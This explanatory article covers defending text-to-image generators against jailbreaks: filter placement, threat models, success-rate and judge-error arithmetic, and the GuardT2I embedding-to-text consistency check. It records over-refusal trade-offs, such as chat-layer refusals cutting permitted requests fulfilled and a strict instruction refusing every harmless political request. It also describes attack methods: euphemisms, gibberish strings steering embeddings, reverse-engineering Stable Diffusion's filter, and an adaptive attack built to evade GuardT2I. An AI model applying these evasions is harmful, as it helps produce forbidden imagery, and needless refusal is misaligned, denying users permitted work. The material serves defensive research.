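# Defending image generators against jailbreaks: consistency checks, retrained filters and red-teaming

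## How an image generator is guarded and where the guards fail

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, one such generator, had more than 10 million users within two months of its release in 2022, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion pictures a week.

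Companies that run image generators forbid some pictures. Google Cloud, for instance, bars customers from using its image models for child sexual abuse, violent extremism, intimate pictures of people who did not consent, encouragement of self-harm, hate speech and harassment. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a forbidden picture past the safeguards. Safeguards are needed because the generators can produce forbidden pictures. They can do so because their vast training data includes such content, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University explained in MIT Technology Review's *Text-to-image AI models can be tricked into generating disturbing images* (2023). Developers filter that data, but Microsoft still assumes in its *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* that image models can produce harmful pictures on request.

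### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user types "a lighthouse at dusk". A prompt filter accepts or refuses the prompt before the system draws anything. The filter may be a list of banned words, a classifier trained on labelled prompts, or a language model. This prompt contains nothing forbidden, so the filter accepts it.

The text encoder then converts the prompt into a list of numbers, called the embedding, which guides the generation of the image. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIP as the most widely used text encoder in image generators.

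Next comes the expensive part. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it draws by removing noise. During training its developers add random noise to pictures, a little at a time, and a network learns to predict the noise. To draw, the system starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes some and repeats. As Zhang and colleagues explain, all of this happens on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The prompt has its effect at every step. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the embedding and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

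noise to remove = prediction without prompt + α × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

If α were 1, the formula would return the prediction with the prompt. In practice α is greater than 1, which pulls the picture harder towards the lighthouse. The network receives only the embedding, not the words, so a string of letters that means nothing to a person can steer it as well as a sentence if the text encoder turns the string into the right embedding.

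Finally, a classifier called the image checker finds a lighthouse in the finished picture and lets the picture through to the user. The system blocks a request if the prompt filter flags the prompt, or if the prompt passes but the image checker flags the picture. Otherwise, it releases the picture.

A forbidden image therefore gets through only if both the prompt filter and the image checker miss it, while a harmless request fails if either one blocks it by mistake. If each check catches 90% of the forbidden requests that reach it, 1 in 100 gets through. If each also stops 3% of harmless requests, almost 6% of them fail. The 1-in-100 figure may not hold, because it assumes that the image checker works as well on prompts that got past the filter as on any others, and attackers will look for prompts on which it does worse.

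Some newer products generate images differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive generator, which produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, inside the same model that conducts the chat. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes other unified models that both read and draw. The blocking rule also applies to these models. A defence that uses a separate text encoder is harder to apply, because these models may not have one.

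### Comparing meanings with numbers

Embeddings matter to a defender because prompts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The values here are invented:

| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| a lighthouse at dusk | (2, 1, 2) |
| a coastal beacon in the evening | (2, 2, 1) |
| a bowl of soup | (1, 2, −2) |

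The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It is calculated by multiplying two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 3 for every list in the table. For the lighthouse and the beacon, the products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. For the lighthouse and the soup, they add up to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Doubling every entry in a list doesn't change its direction, so (4, 2, 4) has a similarity of 1 with (2, 1, 2).

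CLIP has one encoder for text and another for pictures. *Mirage* (2026) explains that CLIP places texts and pictures of similar meaning close together. A program can therefore measure how close a finished picture is to a word.

Closeness between embeddings is only a rough guide to harm, though. Wang and colleagues compare two prompts that describe the same scene and differ by one word, which makes the second forbidden, yet their embeddings are close together. They also gathered more than 35,000 prompts, some harmless, some openly harmful and some produced by attack programs, and plotted their CLIP embeddings on a map. The harmful and harmless groups had different centres but overlapped considerably. Wang and colleagues put this down to the encoder summing up a whole prompt in one list of numbers, which mixes a small harmful part with everything innocent around it. Any cut-off on such a map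 will let some harmful prompts through or stop some harmless ones, and usually both.

### Three places for a safeguard

A defender can act before the system draws the picture, while it draws, or afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that prompt filters are the common first barrier because they are convenient and need little computation. Refusing a prompt also saves all the computation of drawing. But a prompt filter never sees the picture, and the prompt is an unreliable guide to what the picture will show. OpenAI met this problem when it built an image checker for its 2023 generator, DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company first labelled the checker's training pictures by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt. The labels were noisy because flagged prompts could still yield safe pictures, so the company had to clean them with a tool that examined the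 pictures themselves. In an early version of DALL·E 3, some entirely innocent prompts also produced suggestive pictures with no attacker involved, which a prompt filter could not have caught.

An image checker can judge the picture itself, but only after the system has used the compute to generate it and the user has waited. Even the fastest setting in OpenAI's Images 2.6 takes about six seconds. A checker can also miss harmful content that its developers didn't choose to look for. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the undocumented checker that came with Stable Diffusion. It computed the CLIP embedding of each picture, measured its cosine similarity to 17 stored embeddings of forbidden concepts, and blacked the picture out if any similarity passed that concept's threshold. The thresholds became stricter if the picture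 was close to any of three further concepts, all depictions of children. The developers had published the concepts only as embeddings, but Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found that all 17 concerned sexual content, so the checker ignored violence and gore.

The filter also made odd mistakes on harmless pictures. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the contrast is hard to explain by chance. Rando and colleagues attribute it to unexpected associations in CLIP's embeddings.

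An image checker can miss a small detail, just as a prompt checker can miss a single word, because one embedding has to represent the whole input. OpenAI assembled 64 test pictures, many with only a small offensive area, and its first classifier caught 1 of them. It caught 50 after OpenAI cleaned the labels, trained it on composite pictures with a small forbidden patch, and had it examine three overlapping crops of each picture. On a separate test set, the share of harmless pictures wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4% after the same changes. Much of the weakness therefore came from the training data and could be fixed.

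The last place to put a guard is the generator itself. Concept erasure changes a generator's weights so that it can no longer draw a chosen subject. A lighter variant leaves the weights alone and steers each picture away from the subject as it is drawn. Neither method needs a filter, which is useful for models that people can download, because anyone running a model on their own machine can delete its filter. But changing the weights can also spoil ordinary pictures of subjects that nobody meant to touch. Wang and colleagues say this is why most companies prefer to detect harmful requests and pictures.

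### Where the guards fail

A jailbreak is a request that one component classifies as harmless and another turns into forbidden content. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of DALL·E 3 would draw forbidden scenes when prompts used harmless words for things that look the same when drawn, and the company concluded that prompt filters were not enough on their own. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) reports a similar mismatch deeper in DALL·E 3, between the language model that revises the prompt and the CLIP embedding that guides the image. Each component may work well by its own standard. The mismatch arises because their developers trained them separately, on different data and for different purposes.

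The first attacks were written by hand. In 2022, Rando and colleagues got past Stable Diffusion's checker with ordinary English prompts. Automated attacks followed within a year. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) gave developers a program that finds problematic prompts at scale. A month later, *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) introduced a tool that did not need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, a requirement the paper called its predecessor's main weakness. SneakyPrompt, another automated attack from 2023, was developed by a team at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities. It needed only the system's responses and obtained nude and violent pictures from both Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. MIT Technology Review reported that after the team alerted the two companies, its prompts stopped working on DALL·E 2, but the tested version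 of Stable Diffusion stayed vulnerable.

Many of SneakyPrompt's prompts looked like gibberish, which a filter can catch. Attackers soon began using language models to write prompts, and the survey by Liu and colleagues lists several such methods from 2023 and 2024. These prompts read like normal requests, so a check for strange text does little to stop them. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports that simple rewording by hand also still gets restricted pictures out of several leading systems.

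### The language model in front

Most people now reach an image generator through a chat product, where a language model reads the request first and can refuse it or rewrite the prompt before passing it on. OpenAI introduced this arrangement with DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed ones and removed the names of public figures. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes a test of 500 prompts meant to produce images of famous people without naming them. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component blocked another 29.0%, and 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure.

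Letting the chat model refuse requests makes an image generator safer but also blocks some permitted requests. OpenAI measured both effects for GPT-4o's image generation in 2025, using an automatic test built from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to break the system. Adding chat refusals to the filters on the prompt and the picture raised the share of outcomes that broke no rule from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%. The test cases were deliberately difficult. On prompts that resembled everyday use, the first share rose only from 92.9% to 93.2%, and the second fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

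Rewriting can also change a prompt's meaning, since the generator no longer receives the text that the user typed. The two texts can differ a lot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that searches the web and expands a basic prompt into a researched plan for the picture. A check on the user's words alone would miss whatever the system adds.

OpenAI's later products check for forbidden content at several points. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system in which a language model screens the request, and a second model that can read both text and pictures examines everything that goes into the generator and the picture that comes out. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For the version called Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a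 forbidden picture that reached the user. Forbidden pictures reached the user for 1.41% of prompts with the other version, Flare, and 1.64% with the older Images 2.0, but these differences could be due to chance.

The results differ widely by subject, which the averages do not show. With Sunburst, only 10.4% of the sexual prompts produced a harmless picture and the safeguards had to block 89.1%, while 90.4% of the political prompts produced a harmless picture without any blocking. If the blocking layers failed, sexual content would be the most likely to get through. OpenAI chose difficult prompts and fixed them in advance, so the percentages do not describe everyday use or measure how well the safeguards stop an attacker who learns from each refusal and tries again.

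## Deciding what the defence must withstand and how to score it

OpenAI's figure of 1.09% for Sunburst holds for one set of prompts, one policy and one way of judging pictures. Changing any of these could change the figure, so a defender has to settle all three before building anything. Security engineers do this in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the threat model should also define success precisely, because two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

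### Content, access and tries

Defining success starts with the content rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" questions that another team had used to test chatbots. Ten were about politics, and OpenAI's rules clearly prohibited answering one of them, plainly allowed answering two, and left seven borderline. A chatbot that answered all ten would have looked thoroughly unsafe, even though only one answer clearly broke the rules. Tests of image generators can mislead in the same way, so the written policy should settle borderline cases, with examples, before testing begins.

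The overall score also depends on the mix of subjects in the test. If a system lets through 10% of violent requests and 1% of sexual ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 5.5%, while a test with 90% sexual requests gives 1.9%. Reporting each subject separately is safer.

The next decision is how much access to assume the attacker has. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A fourth is having no way to query the target.

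| Access | What the attacker can see | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights and internal values | A model that anyone can download |
| Black-box with scores | Each output and the system's confidence in it | A filter that returns a score |
| Black-box, outputs only | Pictures and refusals | A chat product |
| No queries | Nothing; the attacker tries prompts on another model and hopes that they carry over | An attacker who gets one chance |

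One product can fall into two rows. A company may keep its generator private but build it on a public text encoder such as CLIP, which gives the attacker white-box access to the encoder and black-box access to everything else. SneakyPrompt showed that refusals also give the attacker useful feedback.

The defender must also decide how many tries to allow the attacker in a test. If a company closes an account after ten refusals, ten is a sensible limit only if the attacker can't open another account. Nasr and colleagues argue against limiting the attacker's computing power in a test, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could break it in 24 hours. A defender worried only about casual misuse can reasonably use a weaker test, but should then claim only that the defence resists casual misuse.

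### Old prompts and adaptive attackers

The simplest test is to run a list of known attack prompts. It is easy to repeat and shows whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability, but it overstates safety. Wang and colleagues warn that harmful prompts can lose their effect as generators change, in which case a low success rate may only reflect the age of the list. They also point out that a defence may resist one family of attacks but not another. And if the developers trained their filter on the same published prompts, the test mostly measures how well the filter memorised them.

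Testing only plainly worded prompts can greatly overstate how well a defence works. *PC²* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT with 240 prompts for politically charged pictures of 36 public figures, such as a leader holding an extremist symbol. The safeguards blocked all 240 in plain English, but after the prompts were rephrased, 86% succeeded with GPT-4o as the language model, 68% with GPT-5 and 76% with GPT-5.1. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that a strict system instruction stopped every attempt, but in some cases the system also refused every harmless political request in the test.

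These tests date from November 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced the generator, so the percentages may not hold for its current products. They are also not strictly one-message rates, because in some runs the chat model first offered several options and the researchers had to reply before it drew anything. The study also shows why the policy has to be decided first. Google's Nano Banana Pro produced images for 77% of the prompts when they were written in plain English. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign of limited prompt filtering, but a more permissive policy would produce the same number.

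In an adaptive test, the testers explain the defence to the attacker, let the attacker keep revising prompts to beat it, and count a success only if the system produces the forbidden picture. Without the last condition, they would also count prompts that pass the filter because they no longer ask for anything forbidden. Choi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system produced a picture, the picture kept the political meaning of the original prompt, and the public figure was recognisable. By that standard, one earlier attack method scored 0% on GPT-4o because its pictures showed anonymous people.

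Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. Another defence relied on a hidden test prompt. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with it, so secrecy gave some protection, but not much.

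None of the 12 defences protects an image generator. Image generators are arguably harder to attack, because the prompt has to pass the filter and still produce the picture the attacker wants, and the picture then has to pass its own check. But four of the 12 defences were filters, and at least three of those were text classifiers of the kind also used to screen image prompts. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the other. A prompt filter for an image generator is unlikely to do much better on its own.

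The political-image study also proposes a defence, which adds a check on the prompt and then one on the picture. Together they cut the attack's success rate with GPT-4o from 86% to 12%. But the study used a fixed test on its existing prompts, which nobody had written to beat the new checks. The success rate could be higher for an attacker who knows about them.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is safe, even if the attack was adaptive. On a selection of their scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people succeeded every time. The comparison favoured the people, because their score combined the results of all entrants in a competition with more than 500 participants. Still, a defender who relied on the automated search alone would have missed almost a third of the vulnerabilities.

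### Scoring a filter

A filter has two error-related rates. Its true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful prompts that it blocks. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks by mistake. Suppose that a filter detects 90% of harmful prompts with 1% false positives, and that users send it a million prompts, of which 1% are harmful:

| Prompts | Blocked | Accepted | Total |
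|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

More than half of the blocked prompts are harmless because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, even though the filter wrongly blocks only 1 in 100 of them. On a test set that is half harmful, 99% of the prompts blocked by the same filter would be harmful. A vendor could honestly quote that figure, but a buyer could learn very little from it about how the filter performs on ordinary traffic. Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a filter classifies correctly, is also a poor measure, because a filter that never blocks anything would score 99%, slightly above this filter's 98.9%.

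Most filters give each input a score and block everything above a cut-off. AUROC compares filters without choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But it covers every possible cut-off, including many that no company would use. For example, a filter might give its highest scores to 5% of harmless prompts, such as those about surgery, followed by all the harmful prompts and then the other 95% of harmless ones. Its AUROC would be 0.95. But to keep false positives down to 1%, the developer would have to put the cut-off among the surgery prompts, above every harmful one, so the filter would catch no harmful prompts.

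Measuring detection at a 1% false positive rate avoids this problem. The tester finds the cut-off at which the filter blocks 1% of harmless inputs, then measures how many harmful ones it catches. Choi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion's image checker this way, using 207 of their forbidden political pictures and 207 harmless pictures of politicians. The checker caught 15% of the forbidden pictures at a 1% false positive rate and 33% at 5%. The poor result is unsurprising because the checker's stored concepts all concern sexual content.

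This measure can also mislead. One per cent of 207 is about two pictures, so the cut-off depends on the scores of a couple of harmless pictures and could change with a new sample. A test needs thousands of harmless inputs to set the cut-off reliably. They should include difficult ones such as medical drawings and classical nudes, because a filter that never blocks a picture of a lighthouse may still block those. The company must also use the cut-off that the test assumed.

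### Scoring an attack in one try or many

The bypass rate is the share of attack prompts that get past a filter, whatever picture results. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end with a forbidden picture reaching the user. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues report attacks with bypass rates above 50% and success rates below 9%. Bypass rates are useful for improving one filter, but they exaggerate the danger to the whole system.

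An attack success rate can also understate a system's vulnerability if the attack was weak or the test was small. A system that releases a forbidden picture on 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of releasing none in 100 attempts.

Researchers also differ in how many tries they give an attack at each request. Some allow one, while others allow hundreds and count the request as a success if any try works. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison of two attacks on a language model in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one, so the comparison can't show which attack is better. They also sent the language model Llama 2 plain requests with no jailbreak, fifty times each and with the model's randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored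 88%, although with a different judge. Anyone who reports a many-try success rate should therefore show that it beats the rate for plain requests given the same number of tries.

If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate that looks negligible for one try can be serious when an attacker keeps trying. With a 5% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that with a 1% chance per try, 90 tries give about a 60% chance.

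Real tries are not independent, though, because some requests are much harder than others. If half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 5% per try, but 20 tries at each request give a success rate of only 44%. If 5% of requests always work and the rest never do, 20 tries give 5%, the same as one. The success rate also rises when attackers learn from each refusal, and falls when the company bans them after a few refusals.

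According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the success rate averaged over many requests tends to follow a power law, in which its negative logarithm falls as a power of the number of tries. The average success rate then approaches 100% much more slowly than the independence formula predicts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the power law does not hold cleanly. A defender would do better to test with as many tries as the threat model allows than to extrapolate from a few.

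A tester can also run each request many times, store the results and calculate the success rate for any smaller number of tries. If 5 of 100 stored tries succeeded, a random sample of 20 would include at least one success 68% of the time. Repeated copies of the same refusal, however, amount to a single try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that the calculated rate describes a real attacker only if the tries differ from one another, and recommends checking how many distinct responses they produced.

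### Who judges the picture

People can label a few hundred pictures, but a large test may produce many thousands, so most researchers use an automated judge. The measured success rate can depend heavily on which judge they choose. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) scored the pictures from one group of attack prompts with three judges. The success rate was 51% with NudeNet, a nudity detector, 12% with Q16, which looks for inappropriate content more broadly, and 1.5% with Stable Diffusion's own checker. Judges of text can also disagree. In tests of language models by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack's success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers. Many of one model's responses had only restated the request.

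Two studies may not be comparable even if they use the same judge. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) runs NudeNet with a cut-off of 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms. A higher cut-off flags fewer pictures, which makes any defence look safer. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) reports that NudeNet has a miss rate of between 4.4% and 14.4% and often fails on poor-quality pictures. A defence that lowers the quality of the generator's pictures could therefore look safer than it is.

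A defence should not be scored with the same classifier that guides it. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a defence that uses NudeNet to steer image generation away from nudity. Scoring the results with NudeNet alone could have overstated the defence's performance, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with a second classifier. Some values changed, but the method still outperformed competing methods.

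When two judges disagree, the tester needs human labels to tell which is right. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe, then discussed their disagreements. Stable Diffusion's image checker matched the agreed labels 59.0% of the time, a second image classifier 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service 89.2%, so the researchers used OpenAI's service as their judge.

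Human labels need a check of their own, and the usual one is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people in that study reached 0.786. Choi and colleagues used a related measure for their five annotators, who reached 0.84 on 20 shared pictures before the main test. They then divided the main test's pictures among the annotators, so the published success rates depend on one person's judgement of each picture.

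Overall agreement between judge and people isn't enough, because the two kinds of mistake have opposite effects. A judge's false positives raise the measured success rate and its misses lower it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation, in which the detection and false positive rates are those of the judge:

measured success rate = detection rate × true success rate + false positive rate × (1 − true success rate)

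They describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of successes with 16% false positives on the first system, and 90% with 30% on the second. Nothing separates the two systems except the judge's mistakes. A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

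true success rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the second system, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50.

False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare, as they should be on a well-defended system. The language-model judge in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) agreed with people on 91.73% of 375 responses, with 8.89% false positives and 7.92% misses. If the true success rate were 1%, the rate measured with that judge would be almost 10%. Repeated tries add to the problem because each is another chance for a false positive. If the mistakes were independent, 20 tries at a request would produce at least one false success about 84% of the time, even if no attack ever succeeded.

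*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice, using 6,642 human labels for language-model outputs produced under attack. The automated judges often did little better than chance, and attacks that rely on many tries gained the most from their errors. The sample contained only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged. Leaving out the easy refusals makes the judges look worse than they would on a full test, but flagged outputs are the ones a success rate counts. The paper recommends multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as harmful. This removes false successes but doesn't restore successes the judge missed. The correction can also be large for images. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) report that success rates of up to roughly 30% fell to near zero under a calibrated judge.

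Human labelling should focus on the pictures most likely to change the measured success rate. When successes are rare, people can check every flagged picture and a random sample of the rest to estimate the misses. For larger tests, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) offers a good example, although its judge scored text. The researchers had a person label 250 responses, with extra ones drawn from near the cut-off, where a small change in score reverses the verdict, and then reweighted the results to match the full set. The person and the judge agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.594. Using the human labels instead of the judge's moved the success rates by up to 7 percentage points but did not reverse the paper's main comparisons. A defender has to repeat the labelling after changing the generator or meeting a new kind of attack, because the judge's error rates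 on the old pictures may not hold for the new ones.

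## Checking the prompt against what the text encoder understood

A prompt filter and an image generator can interpret the same prompt differently, partly because the filter is often developed separately. A company may buy a general moderation service or download a classifier built to catch abusive comments. Wang and colleagues describe such filters' decisions as only weakly aligned with the generator. A better filter of the same kind would make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes would still differ from those of the generator's text encoder.

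Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, describe attacks that exploit this by replacing explicit words with euphemisms and indirect phrases, or by adding meaningless-looking strings that move the embedding towards forbidden content. *Mind the Gap* calls the disagreement the filter-generator discrepancy and uses it to prepare attacks without querying the target, so the company's logs contain no refusals that could reveal the preparation.

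A defender can also check how the encoder interpreted a prompt by using a program to turn the embedding back into words. The system can then compare those words with the prompt and treat a mismatch as a warning. This is a consistency check, which compares how two parts of the pipeline interpret the same request. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) built one for Stable Diffusion in *GuardT2I*.

### Turning the embedding back into words

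GuardT2I leaves the generator unchanged and adds a separate language model that translates prompt embeddings into English. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. To make the predictions depend on the prompt's embedding too, Yang and colleagues took a publicly available 24-layer model and added cross-attention, a standard way to feed one network's output into another, to each layer.

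The training data are easy to produce. The developers take a caption, run it through the generator's own text encoder and store the resulting embedding next to the caption. They then train the translator to reproduce the caption from the embedding. Yang and colleagues did this with 10 million captions drawn at random from LAION-COCO, a public collection of 600 million. The training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one caption is

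L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_t | y_0, …, y_{t−1}; e), summed over t = 1, …, n

Here e is the embedding, y_1 to y_n are the caption's words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words), y_0 marks the start of the text, and θ is the set of the translator's weights. The term p_θ is the probability the translator assigns to the correct next word. Suppose it assigns the four correct words in "a lighthouse at dusk" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.18, and the loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.71. If further training raises all four to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.42. During training the translator always receives the true earlier words, even where it would have predicted them wrongly, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

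The training captions need no labels marking them as harmful or harmless, and they include no attack prompts, so the translator can't overfit to past attacks. But the captions must be unfiltered. A translator trained without sexual captions would describe a sexual embedding as something else.

Training on captions also makes the translator useful against gibberish. Because it has only learned to write captions, it tends to produce one for any embedding. If a meaningless string steers the generator towards a forbidden picture, the translator will usually turn the string's embedding into a plain English description of something close to that picture.

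The whole training run took about 768 GPU-hours on RTX 4090 cards, or four days on eight of them. Most companies can afford that, but they may have to repeat the training for other generators. A translator is trained on the embeddings of one particular encoder, and many newer generators use larger encoders than the one in the Stable Diffusion version that Yang and colleagues protected.

### Two tests on the recovered text

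The system first searches the recovered text for words on a list. Yang and colleagues used 25 terms, nearly all of them sexual, and a developer can add more without retraining. If the search finds nothing, a second model compares the recovered text with the user's prompt. It turns each into a sentence embedding and computes their similarity, and the system stops the request if the similarity falls below a threshold.

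To illustrate both tests, suppose a company forbids pictures of lighthouses, its list contains only the word "lighthouse", and the threshold is 0.70.

| What the user types | Text recovered from the embedding | Listed word? | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bowl of soup | a bowl of soup on a table | No | 0.93 | Accepted |
| a lighthouse at dusk | a lighthouse at dusk | Yes | 0.99 | Blocked |
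| a meaningless string | a lighthouse by the sea | Yes | 0.06 | Blocked |
| another meaningless string | a white tower with a lamp on a cliff | No | 0.09 | Blocked |
| an engraving of an astrolabe | an engraving of a clock and a plate | No | 0.61 | Blocked by mistake |
| a coastal beacon in the evening | a coastal beacon in the evening | No | 0.98 | Accepted by mistake |

A list of banned words applied to the prompt would miss both meaningless strings. Here the list catches one of them because it is applied to the recovered text. The similarity test catches the other, whose recovered text contains no listed words. The astrolabe prompt fails because the word was rare in the translator's training data, which makes its translation unreliable. The beacon prompt gets through because its embedding and recovered text both match it, and the listed word appears in neither the prompt nor the recovered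 text.

In the examples that Yang and colleagues print, five harmless prompts score between 0.90 and 1.00 and seven attack prompts between 0.01 and 0.37. The researchers picked these examples, but their measurements also show that the similarity test contributes far more to detection than the word list. Averaged over four sets of attack prompts, the word list alone reached an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. The similarity test alone reached 0.95, and adding the list raised that by only about 0.01.

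On Yang and colleagues' hardware, GuardT2I's two steps took 0.059 seconds in total, while image generation with Stable Diffusion took almost 18 seconds. The check can run while the generator is working and stop it early if the prompt is rejected, so an accepted prompt takes no longer than before. Because GuardT2I only reads the embedding, it can't make accepted pictures worse.

In a chat product where a language model expands the user's prompt, the developer must decide which version to compare with the recovered text. If the model turns "a lighthouse at dusk" into a paragraph about waves, clouds and painting style, the recovered text will resemble that paragraph more than the user's four words, so comparing it with the user's words would produce many false alarms. Comparing it with the paragraph avoids them, but the check then misses cases where the chat model turned a harmless request into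 a forbidden one. Long paragraphs may also cause problems, because Yang and colleagues trained the translator on captions and warn that the embedding can lose information.

### An attacker who knows about the check

Yang and colleagues argue that GuardT2I is hard to evade even for an attacker who knows how it works. To get the forbidden picture, the attacker must keep the prompt's embedding close to that picture's meaning. If the translator works, the text it recovers from the embedding will then describe the picture. The prompt must resemble this text to pass the similarity test, but then it is no longer disguised, and an ordinary filter has a fair chance of catching it.

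The argument depends on the translator being accurate on embeddings unlike any in its training data, which are the embeddings that an attack program produces. It also depends on some part of the system flagging the plain-language description as forbidden. A list of 25 sexual terms will often miss descriptions of violence or politics.

To test the argument, the researchers adapted MMA-Diffusion, a white-box attack that several of them had helped develop. They used full knowledge of GuardT2I and added a second objective, which was to pass the similarity test. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much of the search went into this second objective. They ran the attack on 100 prompts at six weights.

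| Weight on passing the check | Prompts that passed GuardT2I | Share of those that gave a forbidden picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 36.0% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 25.5% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 25.5% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 25.8% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 18.8% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 12.7% | 9% |

The success rate is the product of the two columns before it, which move in opposite directions, as the argument implies. Raising the share of prompts that passed the check from 33% to 71% cut the share of passing prompts that worked from 36% to under 13%, so the conflict is real for this attack.

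The success rate is harder to rely on. When Yang and colleagues doubled the number of search steps, the best result rose from 16% to 24%. With 100 prompts, some of that rise could be chance, but nothing suggests that the attack had reached its limit. The longer search took about half an hour per prompt on one GPU, so at a 24% success rate an attacker would find about a dozen working prompts a day. GuardT2I therefore falls well short of the 24-hour standard set by Nasr and colleagues.

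A real attacker could also try all six weights on the same prompt and keep whatever worked. The table doesn't show how many of the 100 prompts succeeded at one or more weights, but the number must be between 16 and 75. It would be 75 only if no prompt succeeded at more than one weight, and the successes surely overlap a good deal.

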